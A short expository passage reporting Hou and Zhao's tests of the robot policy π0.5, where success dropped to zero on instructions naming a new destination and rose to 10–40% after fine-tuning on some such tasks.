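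A small change in an instruction's wording can also make a policy fail. In Hou and Zhao's tests before fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 29% of attempts when the instruction named a different object to move, but in none of 260 attempts when it named a different destination. After the policy had trained on five of the added tasks, its success rate on those with a new destination was between 10% and 40%, so the robot could physically make at least some of these movements.
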